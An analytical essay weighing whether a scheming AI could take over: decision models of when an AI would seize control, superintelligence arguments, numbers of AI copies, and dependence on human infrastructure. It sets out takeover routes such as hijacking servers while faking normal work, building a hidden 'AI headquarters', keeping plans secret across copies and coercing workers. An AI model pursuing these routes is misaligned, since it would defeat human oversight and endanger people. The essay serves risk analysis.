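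People can't bargain with a scheming AI while they believe it is loyal, and the AI takes a risk by telling them otherwise. Redwood Research points out that people would remember what they learned in a failed negotiation, while the AI by default would forget it. Redwood suggests that AI companies regularly ask their models whether they want a deal.

### A model in which the AI always wins

Saklakov (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. In his model, an AI earns one unit of reward for each period it keeps running, and values each period slightly less than the one before. In each period, there is a fixed probability that people will shut it down permanently. The AI can remove that risk by seizing control, but doing so brings a one-time loss of reward.

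An AI that discounts the future by 1% per period and faces a 1% risk of shutdown each period would value cooperating at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 units. It would value seizing control at 99 units minus any losses from the takeover itself, so it would gain by seizing control if those losses were below about 49 units. If the discount and the risk were both 10%, the losses would have to be below about 3.7 units. A very short-sighted AI, which discounts the future by half each period, wouldn't seize control even if it lost nothing in the takeover.

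Saklakov then argues that if people know the AI would lose nothing by confronting them, they should shut it down first, and the AI should expect them to. He concludes that no stable peace is possible unless the AI would be worse off fighting.

The model assumes that takeover attempts always succeed, so none of this is evidence that they would. Suppose instead that an attempt itself uses up none of the AI's rewards, but failure ends them all. The AI in the first example would then need a chance of success above about 51%. If the risk of shutdown rose from 1% to 10% per period, cooperating would be worth only about 9 units, and a chance of just over 9% would be enough.

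The fixed odds also explain why the AI in the model should strike immediately or never. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting improved the AI's chances or reduced its losses from attacking. Karnofsky describes that situation, in which an AI might cooperate for years even though it could gain by attacking immediately. People wouldn't necessarily strike first either, because the model assumes they know the AI's incentives, which a successful schemer would hide. Peace could therefore last a long time, until the AI chose to attack.

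### AI systems that act irrationally

Everything so far assumes that the AI weighs its options sensibly. Karnofsky expects that many AI systems won't always be rational, and that some may cause mayhem even when doing so is foolish. Carlsmith notes that an AI might also never think of a takeover plan it would have liked, or might start on one and then abandon it for another priority.

Many reckless attempts could make the overall success rate low even if patient attempts usually succeed. Suppose 90 reckless attempts each have a 2% chance of success, while 10 patient ones each have an 80% chance. The overall success rate is just under 10%, but more than four-fifths of the expected takeovers come from the patient attempts. The reckless ones would probably also come first, so people might see dozens of failures and conclude that takeover is nearly impossible. Those failures would be weak evidence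 about an AI that was still waiting, though they could lower its chances if they led people to build strong enough defences.

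## Does superhuman intelligence make success nearly certain?

A patient AI might wait to attempt a takeover until it was far more intelligent than any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think such an attempt would almost certainly succeed. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2025), guesses that their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at about 95–99%, which implies that the chance of success is at least as high.

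Most other estimates are lower. Forecasters disagree about how much more capable the AI would be than those defending against it, and about how much that advantage would help in a real conflict.

### The argument from chess

The argument for near-certainty has four steps:

1. An AI can become much better than people at predicting the world and steering it towards the outcomes it wants.
2. A much better planner finds options that its opponents don't see, including some they believe to be impossible.
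3. Opponents can't prepare for options they can't foresee.
4. So if the AI wants control and people try to stop it, the AI will win, even though nobody can say how.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that someone can be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. Their example, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the chess program Stockfish 17. An ordinary player can't predict its moves, since that would take equal skill, but can easily predict that it will win. The rules of chess determine where every line of play leads. Nobody can work through them all, but a stronger player knows where more of them lead. So when Stockfish makes a move that looks like a blunder, an ordinary player should conclude that they have misjudged the position.

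The book makes the same point with a parable, which Alexander quotes. In it, gods look at early humans, who have no claws, armour or poison. The god of the hominids predicts that they will walk on the Moon. The god of the redwoods objects that no ape's metabolism can produce rocket fuel.

The board game Go provides a real example of the second step. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the move helped it win. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would have played there at about one in ten thousand. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years, and nothing in the game is hidden from the players.

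To take over, an AI would have to carry out a clever plan as well as find one. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI could use to gain control: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these superpowers if it greatly exceeds the rest of civilisation at that task. One superpower might lead to the others. For instance, an AI that could improve its own intelligence could learn to hack, and then steal the money and computing power it lacked.

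The philosopher Leonard Dung gives a more formal version of the argument. His premises are that by 2100 people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity, that they will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, and that it will then succeed. The last premise is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" only if it would succeed when it tried. Any doubt about success therefore belongs in the first premise, that people will be able to build such an AI. Someone who gives a particular AI a 60% chance of winning should be only 60% confident that it is capable in Dung's sense.

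Dung supports that claim mainly by arguing that humans dominate other mammals because of their cognitive abilities. He adds that AI systems would think faster than people, never tire, and might design better successors. A later paper, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), says only that a "sufficiently intelligent" system could plausibly dominate humanity. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't specify how intelligent the system would need to be.

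### How a real conflict differs from chess

Chess players start with equal pieces, but an AI in a laboratory would start with no army, territory or legal standing, against people who have all three. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates how much a starting handicap would weaken AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person. It puts AlphaZero at about 3,500 on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, and values a pawn at about 200 points. On those figures, AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1,500, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily.

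This calculation probably underestimates skill. Leela Queen Odds, a program trained to play without its queen against people, has since beaten many titled players in fast games, though people do better with more time to think. Skill still can't overcome every disadvantage, since no program can win with only a king.

People might also give an AI the resources it lacks. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and keeping them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, plan election campaigns and make their users rich. People who refuse their help lose out to people who accept it, so the chimpanzees gradually gain influence outside the laboratory. If AI gains influence the same way, a lack of resources will handicap a late takeover attempt much less than an early one.

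Chess also has no hidden information, whereas an AI planning a takeover may not know whether it is in a test or who is watching it. Poker is a better comparison here. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands, but the professionals could easily have come out ahead by luck over a single evening. An AI that gets only one chance at takeover is in a position more like Libratus's on a single evening than over the whole match.

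On the other hand, a world with unknown rules allows more surprises than chess does, and the more intelligent side should be better at finding them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use technology that people didn't know was possible, and they compare its victims to Aztecs facing guns. The unknowns make any particular plan less reliable, but they also give the AI more plans to choose from.

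Even very strong players have blind spots. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can't achieve anything. A person can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White. This rarely helps a human opponent, who would first have to steer the game into such a position. In Go, though, the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top program in 2023. He used a weakness that researchers had found by training a second program to beat the first.

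The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website answers "No" to whether people could exploit an AI's critical weakness. The Go result suggests this is too confident, at least for AI systems people can study in advance. But finding the Go AI's weakness took many practice games, and a scheming AI might not have the same one.

### Slow experiments

An AI that wanted a new weapon would probably have to test it. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse would shorten the trip to 72 minutes, making it only two and a half times faster.

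They think an intelligent AI could get around much of this delay. It could learn more from existing data, run many quick tests in parallel, or build a device that would work whichever of its theories was true. They point out that Einstein's general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 1919. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods.

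These examples suggest that the delay would shrink, but not that it would disappear. Finishing a fifteen-year project two years early shortens it by 13%. Einstein could test his theory against Mercury's orbit because astronomers had already spent decades measuring it. An AI might need data that nobody has collected, such as how a new pathogen spreads or whether a particular army would obey forged orders, and each experiment would give people another chance to notice the plan.

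Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that almost nobody has estimated how long advanced AI would take to develop specific technologies. It proposes that researchers choose a technology, specify the number of AI workers and their equipment, and work out the time required. Without such estimates for the weapons an AI might use in a takeover, it is hard to justify much confidence about whether the need to run experiments would hold it back.

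### How large would the margin be?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) distinguishes supercapabilities from superpowers. A supercapability is an ability far beyond today's human level, while a superpower is an ability that others can't match. Suppose an AI can hack a thousand times better than any person today. If banks and armies have equally good AI defending their computers, its skill is a supercapability but not a superpower. Comparing the AI with an unaided person therefore exaggerates its advantage over the defenders.

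Carlsmith also distinguishes AI systems that are better than humans from ones that are arbitrarily capable. An AI more persuasive than any human politician might win elections but still fail to talk a general into firing on his own capital. The chess argument is strongest for AI systems with almost unlimited abilities, but developers will probably first build ones that are only somewhat better than humans.

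The philosopher William MacAskill disputes how quickly the gap would grow. In a 2025 exchange about the book, he guessed that once AI did all AI research, a year would bring about as much progress as three to five years do now. He gave a much larger jump a 10–20% chance. He also asked how anyone could be so confident that safety work would fall short, given that AI systems could help with it and people could find ways to gain extra time. Defenders of the book replied that those who rely on this work should have to show it will be enough. A forecast, though, shouldn't assume either side is right by default. If nobody knows whether the defences will be good enough, the probability that a takeover succeeds should be well away from both 0 and 100%.

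*More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review of the book, argues that the book's certainty depends on a sudden leap from subhuman to superhuman AI, and on a single system that no other AI can counter. Yudkowsky has denied that his arguments need a fast leap. The chess argument doesn't need one, since Stockfish would beat a person just as easily if its programmers had taken a century to build it. But slow progress would give people more time to strengthen their defences and learn from failed attempts, which would reduce the AI's advantage. Carlsmith warns that such lessons may become rarer as AI improves, because more strategic systems are better at anticipating correction.

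### Which skills would decide the conflict?

Great intelligence doesn't reliably bring power among humans. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person in history. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Physicists don't run the world, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. AI companies mainly train their models in skills like coding, which Patel thinks have little to do with gaining power.

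Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nerds don't run the world. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, they use "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice, rather than what separates nerds from jocks, so it would include a politician's charm as well as a physicist's reasoning. This answers Patel's objection, but it means that superhuman mathematics or coding is only partial evidence of superhuman intelligence in this sense.

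Patel himself points out that a country full of people like Trevithick built an empire. One reader replied that cooperating AI systems could likewise combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of people.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI has little room to improve on people at some important skills. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. These skills surely have some limit, but it may be far above human level. Six-day weather forecasts are much better than they were in 1990, even though nobody can forecast the weather six months ahead.

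Forecasting contests can test part of this prediction. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares teams of professional forecasters with teams of AI bots. The professionals had a clear lead in the rounds up to spring 2025, but AI systems have improved quickly, so those results are weak evidence about current ones.

Forecasting would matter a lot in a conflict because many plans depend on how people will react. An AI that only matched the best human teams at forecasting would have a far smaller advantage over people than the chess engine Stockfish has in chess.

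AI has advanced especially fast in mathematics. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, reaching gold-medal standard.

A mathematician can fail thousands of times with little harm, and can often check a proof by computer before publishing it. Many failures would ruin an AI's takeover attempt, and the AI can't prove in advance that a general will believe its lies. Mathematical ability would be more useful for breaking codes or designing better AI, where an AI can also test its ideas privately. Success in mathematics is therefore better evidence that an AI could build up its capabilities in secret than that it would win an open conflict.

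### Humans and chimpanzees

The oldest argument for near-certainty is that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and now decide whether chimpanzees survive. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the smarter animal doesn't always win, since chimpanzees are cleverer than most animals but don't rule over them. The essay suggests that humans crossed a qualitative divide, and that whether AI would cross another is an open question. Its author sees no reason to be 90% confident that it would.

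Much of humans' advantage over other animals seems to come from culture. For most of our species' history, people with brains much like ours had little more power than other large animals. Their power grew as each generation added to the knowledge of the last. In a 2007 experiment, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to apes and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others.

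This could make AI more dangerous, because an AI can start with most of humanity's written knowledge and copies of it can share whatever they learn. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a more capable species can take control without the other even understanding what is happening. But it is only one case, and chimpanzees had almost none of the advantages that people would have against an early AI. People have humanity's written knowledge too, and they would have designed the AI, tested it and controlled its electricity supply.

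### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Human conquests are a closer comparison in some ways, because both sides had language, armies and governments. Kokotajlo, who gave Carlsmith's fifth premise a probability of 95%, has used three conquests from the early sixteenth century as precedents for AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with forces tiny by local standards. Kokotajlo infers that a small group can take over a large region with modest advantages in technology, experience and cunning.

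Disease and local allies also helped the Spanish a great deal. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He came back with tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs. By then, smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession.

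Weapons mattered too. When Pizarro ambushed and captured the emperor, his men used steel swords, horses and guns to kill thousands of mostly unarmed attendants without losing a single Spaniard. Nobody can say how much of the victory each factor explains, because they worked together. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons, and thinks the expeditions would probably have failed if any one of these had been missing.

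Afonso's conquests are better evidence for Kokotajlo's view, since the peoples of the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. He relied mainly on ships, cannon and local allies. But he failed to take Aden in 1513, and he captured ports rather than the large empires inland.

Famous conquests are also a biased sample, and any estimate of how often attempted conquests succeed has to include failures like Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition. He marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived.

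The three conquerors show that a small force can defeat a much larger one that is divided and surprised. But they aren't evidence that greater intelligence guarantees victory, because the Europeans weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered and several times came close to disaster. The conquests suggest that an AI might need a smaller advantage than people assume, but that the result might depend heavily on luck.

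### How margin and decisiveness combine

Economists use a formula called a contest success function to turn two sides' strengths into a chance of winning. Gordon Tullock introduced a common version in 1980:

P = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Dᵐ)

Here A is the attacker's strength and D is the defenders', counting weapons, allies and tools as well as intelligence. The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage is. If m is 0, strength makes no difference and each side has a 50% chance. An AI with twice the defenders' strength has a 67% chance of winning if m is 1, and a 97% chance if m is 5.

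Chess has a high m partly because a game contains many moves, so small advantages add up. A player with a 55% chance of winning each point would win a best-of-101 match about 84% of the time, and a best-of-1,001 match more than 99% of the time. If one mistake can ruin a secret plan, however, more steps may lower the chance of success. If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 97% chance of working, the chance that they all work is 54%. An AI that raised each step's chance to 99.9% would have a 98% chance of completing the plan.

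The table shows how the margin and m combine. The figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows the real values.

| AI's strength compared with the defenders' | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 33% | 11% |
| Twice as strong | 67% | 89% |
| Ten times as strong | 91% | 99.9% |

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to the bottom right, since they expect a huge margin and think that better planning is decisive. Patel, Narayanan and Kapoor are nearer the top left, because they doubt that intelligence alone brings much power or that AI can far surpass people in the skills that do. MacAskill disagrees mainly about the margin. Raising m lowers the AI's chances if it is weaker than the defenders. For example, someone who thinks the AI would be half as strong as the defenders should lower their estimate from 33% to 11% if they become convinced that strength is more decisive.

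The formula can't settle the dispute, because strength has no natural unit. An advantage of 32 to 1 with m at 1 gives the same 97% as an advantage of 2 to 1 with m at 5. Someone who thinks that either the top-left or the bottom-right figure is correct would have to be about 93% sure of the bottom-right one to give the AI a 95% chance of success. That much confidence seems unjustified for an early attempt, when the AI may be only slightly better than people and still short of resources. It is easier to defend for a late attempt by AI systems that are far more capable than any defender and already control much of the economy.

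## Could AIs no smarter than people win by numbers?

A takeover might not require superhuman intelligence. A company that has trained one human-level AI can run many copies of it, and the copies might outnumber and outspend the people trying to stop them. Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He compared the copies to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

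In the podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said that people can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human. He meant the most capable humans, and imagined a population of AIs as capable as top scientists, engineers and financial traders. Such a population would be far more formidable than the same number of ordinary people.

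### From training to copies

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the hardware that trained it can later run a great many copies. Researchers measure computing work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Karnofsky made four assumptions:

- Human-level AI arrives around 2036, as one model that can do whatever a person can do when working remotely from a computer.
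- Training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP.
- Each copy does about as much work as one person and needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
- After training, the developer can spend the same amount of computing power again on running copies.

Dividing 10³⁰ by 10¹⁴ gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, enough for the developer to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

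Karnofsky took his figures for computing power from the ranges in Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He chose values consistent with human-level AI arriving early. Under the report's central assumptions, it would arrive later and even more copies could run.

Even more copies could run at once. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 review of estimates like this one, assumes training lasts 100 days, which is common for leading models. Hardware that can do 10³⁰ FLOP in 100 days could run about 1.2 billion of Karnofsky's copies at once. Karnofsky also expected the population to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

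### The same calculation in 2026

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1/2,000 of what Karnofsky assumed, and by his estimate of the compute each copy needs, it would be enough to run only about 160,000 copies. Newer models may have used more. *Counting AGIs* projected 9.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run of 2026, which would be enough for roughly twice as many copies.

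The computing power needed to run each copy is also uncertain. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that GPT-4 needed about 10¹² FLOP to produce one token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. He treated ten tokens a second as human speed, so each copy needed 10¹³ FLOP per second, a tenth of Karnofsky's figure. In a scenario for more advanced AI, he assumed that each copy would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, but that far more computing power would be available.

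| Assumptions | FLOP available | FLOP per second for each copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| Grok 4's training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| Projected largest run of 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 310,000 |
| Grok 4's training run, Davidson's GPT-4 running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 1.6 million |
| Davidson's advanced scenario | 10³⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 3 trillion |

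The amount of available computing power affects the result most. A tenfold change in either input changes the number of copies tenfold, but the available FLOP in the table vary by a factor of two billion, while the computing power needed to run each copy varies by a factor of only a thousand. Karnofsky's 300 million therefore depends mainly on the assumption that human-level AI needs an enormous training run. If it arrives sooner, after a smaller run, the same method gives a much smaller population.

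But a company isn't limited to the computing power of one training run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the world's new chips could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, from 2025 to 2027 to work out how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

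Agents running on today's best models could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Since an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, that would take roughly 33 million to 167 million agents running at once. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound. The choice of model affects this estimate most.

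The world's capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that it grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. A developer whose capacity grew 4.6-fold every year would go from 160,000 copies to 300 million in about five years. At 2.6-fold a year, it would take about eight.

It therefore seems realistic to expect hundreds of millions of agents by the late 2020s, years before Karnofsky's date. It is less clear whether they would be as capable as skilled people. Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) that OpenAI could run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, but Li and Bye note that the quality of agents' work varies.

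### Advantages of being copies

A human conspirator has to find people who share the same aim, and any of them might go to the police. Copies of a scheming AI would probably share its aims from the start, and they would be used to working together. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes how the model splits a large job among separate instances, which report back when they finish.

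Small teams of copies can already do substantial work this way. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 instances of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Without active human intervention, they wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, for $20,000. The resulting compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system.

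Software is a favourable case because agents can test whether their code runs. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* warns that systems with many agents create new coordination and reliability problems. The work of sixteen agents on a shared codebase is also weak evidence about how well a million agents could secretly run a war.

A country takes two decades to raise and educate an engineer, but a company can start another copy of an AI almost at once, with everything the model learned in training. Copies don't automatically share what they learn on the job. A copy has to leave notes for the others, or the developer has to include the lesson in later training.

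Speed is another advantage, but it varies by task. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that AI works 10 to 100 times as fast as people on code and documents, but no faster than people at operating ordinary office software, where agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

With a fixed amount of computing power, running AIs faster means running fewer of them. The hardware in Davidson's estimate could produce 3 million tokens a second, which he counted as 300,000 copies at human speed. It could instead run 30,000 copies at ten times human speed, but assuming 300,000 copies at that speed would count speed twice. The faster copies would do no more work in total, though they might finish an attack before people could organise a response.

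### A country of geniuses

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses appears in about 2027 and can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He doesn't give a probability of takeover, but he writes that if the country chose to, it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", either by military means or through influence and control.

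Amodei thinks the best objection is that the geniuses would have no bodies. He replies that they could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, or design new ones. They might not need these machines, since people often act on behalf of someone they have never met.

Amodei's figure of 50 million falls within Li and Bye's range for today's best models. But the geniuses he imagines are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, so his argument depends on their ability as well as their numbers. Someone could agree with him about these geniuses and still doubt that 50 million copies of a human-level AI would win.

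### How many copies could take part?

Large numbers don't guarantee control. Around 1900, Britain ruled nearly 300 million people in India with about a thousand senior civil servants and an army of a little over 200,000, most of them Indian. Britain could do this partly because its subjects were divided and it controlled the weapons. Copies of an AI would be far less divided, but at first people would control the weapons.

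Karnofsky assumes that AI systems around the world coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks what would happen next. This is a reasonable way to separate whether they could win from whether they would try. But it also treats every copy as a potential attacker, including those people rely on for help, and different models might not cooperate at all.

Most copies would also have other work to do. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measured the growth in use among the company's own researchers. People who depend on agents for their work would probably notice if much of the computing power they used produced nothing for them.

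Suppose the world has 100 million AI agents, 30% of them run the scheming model, and each of those can secretly spend 1% of its effort on a takeover. Together they would do the work of 300,000 full-time agents. That is still a very large organisation, but it is only 0.3% of the 100 million. If they diverted 10% of their effort, they would do the work of 3 million, but someone would be more likely to notice.

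### The off switch

The copies run on machines that people own. Karnofsky accepts that if the plan became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so two governments have most of it on their territory. Even if people shut down 99.9% of 100 million agents, though, 100,000 would be left.

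The AI systems would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories without people switching them off. Human allies who were paid or threatened might rent or buy one for them. The AI systems might instead take over a company's servers and fake the signs of normal work. From there they could expand and build weapons until governments hesitated to attack them, as they do with many small countries today.

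Keeping AI scarce might not prevent this. If people ran only a few human-level AI systems, most of the world's chips would be available for an escaped system to hack or rent. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

These routes are possible, but Karnofsky doesn't estimate how likely any of them is to work. A large population would help with some steps, such as finding security holes or earning money, but much less with keeping a factory hidden or keeping human allies loyal. Until the AI systems have a secure headquarters, they could still lose their 300 million copies, so that number is mostly a measure of how much they have at risk.

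### Secrecy and shared weaknesses

A bigger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed. If each participating copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the plan away, 100 copies would keep the secret 99% of the time. With 10,000 copies, that would fall to 37%, and with 100,000 the plan would almost certainly get out.

This calculation assumes the copies slip up independently, but they may not. If one copy is good at hiding its aims, the others probably are too, so a large group of copies might keep a secret much better than the same number of people. Their payments, messages and use of computing power would still leave traces.

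Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He compares the AI systems to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids doomed attacks and then rises up quickly once it sees a real chance of winning. If the copies needed little preparation, there would be little to detect, but setting up a headquarters with servers, factories and weapons takes a lot of preparation, which gives people more time to discover the plan.

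Copies also share their model's blind spots, so a million of them could check a plan thoroughly and all miss the same flaw. If 101 independent experts are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time, but if 101 equally accurate copies all make the same mistakes, their vote is still right only 60% of the time. Real copies would fall in between, because their answers vary with their instructions and with chance.

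Defenders could take advantage of the similarity between copies of a model. A message that tricks one copy into revealing its aims might work on all of them, and defenders can test messages on a copy in a laboratory as often as they like. If researchers find reliable proof that one copy is scheming, they have reason to distrust every copy, and the developer knows where most of them are running, whereas police who persuade one member of a human conspiracy to inform still have to find the rest.

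## How far would an AI depend on human-run infrastructure?

However many copies an AI has, they all run on machines that people build, power and repair. If those people stopped working, the copies would eventually stop too. An AI that wants lasting control therefore has to keep people working or find a way to do without them.

### What keeps a frontier model running

In November 2026, the largest AI data centre was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was third with 824. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other equipment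 add 20–40% at peak.

Developers of the largest data center campuses proposed in 2025 plan to build and run their own off-grid power supplies, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). An AI on such a campus could survive a grid blackout, but the generators would still need fuel and mechanics.

Computing hardware also breaks often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults and other problems interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. Software could usually restart the job, but it couldn't replace broken parts.

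Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, it had 72.5% of the world market for making chips to other firms' designs, and Samsung came second with 5.9%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

Other countries have found Taiwan's chip industry hard to copy. King's College London's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* points to knowledge built up over decades, a dense network of suppliers and an exceptional engineering workforce. An AI that seized one of TSMC's factories but lost the engineers who work there might be unable to run it.

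Some of these needs are far more urgent than others. Without cooling, chips overheat or shut down within minutes. Backup generators might run for days before their fuel ran out. A shortage of new chips would do damage much more slowly. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after six and a half years.

An AI could also survive on much less hardware than it uses today. Epoch AI (2026) expects the finished Colossus 2 to match 1.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 1,200 per megawatt. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If each copy of the AI needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as Karnofsky assumed, one megawatt of chips running at full speed could run about 12,000 copies. A site with a hundredth of New Carlisle's power could run more than 100,000. Such a site would be much easier to power than a giant data centre, but the AI would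 still have to replace its chips eventually.

### Would an AI that disabled society disable itself?

One objection to many takeover stories is that an AI can't destroy human society without destroying itself. A pandemic or an attack on the power grid might defeat people, but it would also leave nobody to run the power stations and chip factories the AI needs.

A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, identified four requirements for an AI to wipe out humanity. According to a summary by The Sociable, a technology news site, the AI would need to have that aim, gain access to important computer-controlled physical systems, persuade or deceive people, and survive without human maintainers. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing extinction would be harder than many people think.

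The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI already in control would be in no hurry and could keep people alive for as long as it needed them. Since takeover doesn't require killing anyone, an AI could take over while it still needed human maintainers, as long as it kept them working.

An AI could pay people to run the infrastructure it needed. A technician at a power station might not know or care who owned it, and some people might help an AI willingly. The AI could also force people to work, as occupying armies do. Russian troops captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022, and Ukrainian staff kept running it under occupation, but the occupiers got little electricity from it. Thousands of the staff left, and the station stopped supplying electricity that September after fighting had repeatedly cut its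 power lines.

An AI that relied on forced labour would have to watch many people who knew how to damage its machines. It could possibly manage this. Dictators depend completely on the labour of the people they rule, yet some have held power for decades because their subjects couldn't all refuse to work at once. But until the AI could do without people, a general strike might stop it. People would arguably still have a realistic way to regain control, so the takeover wouldn't yet be complete.

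### Self-sufficiency

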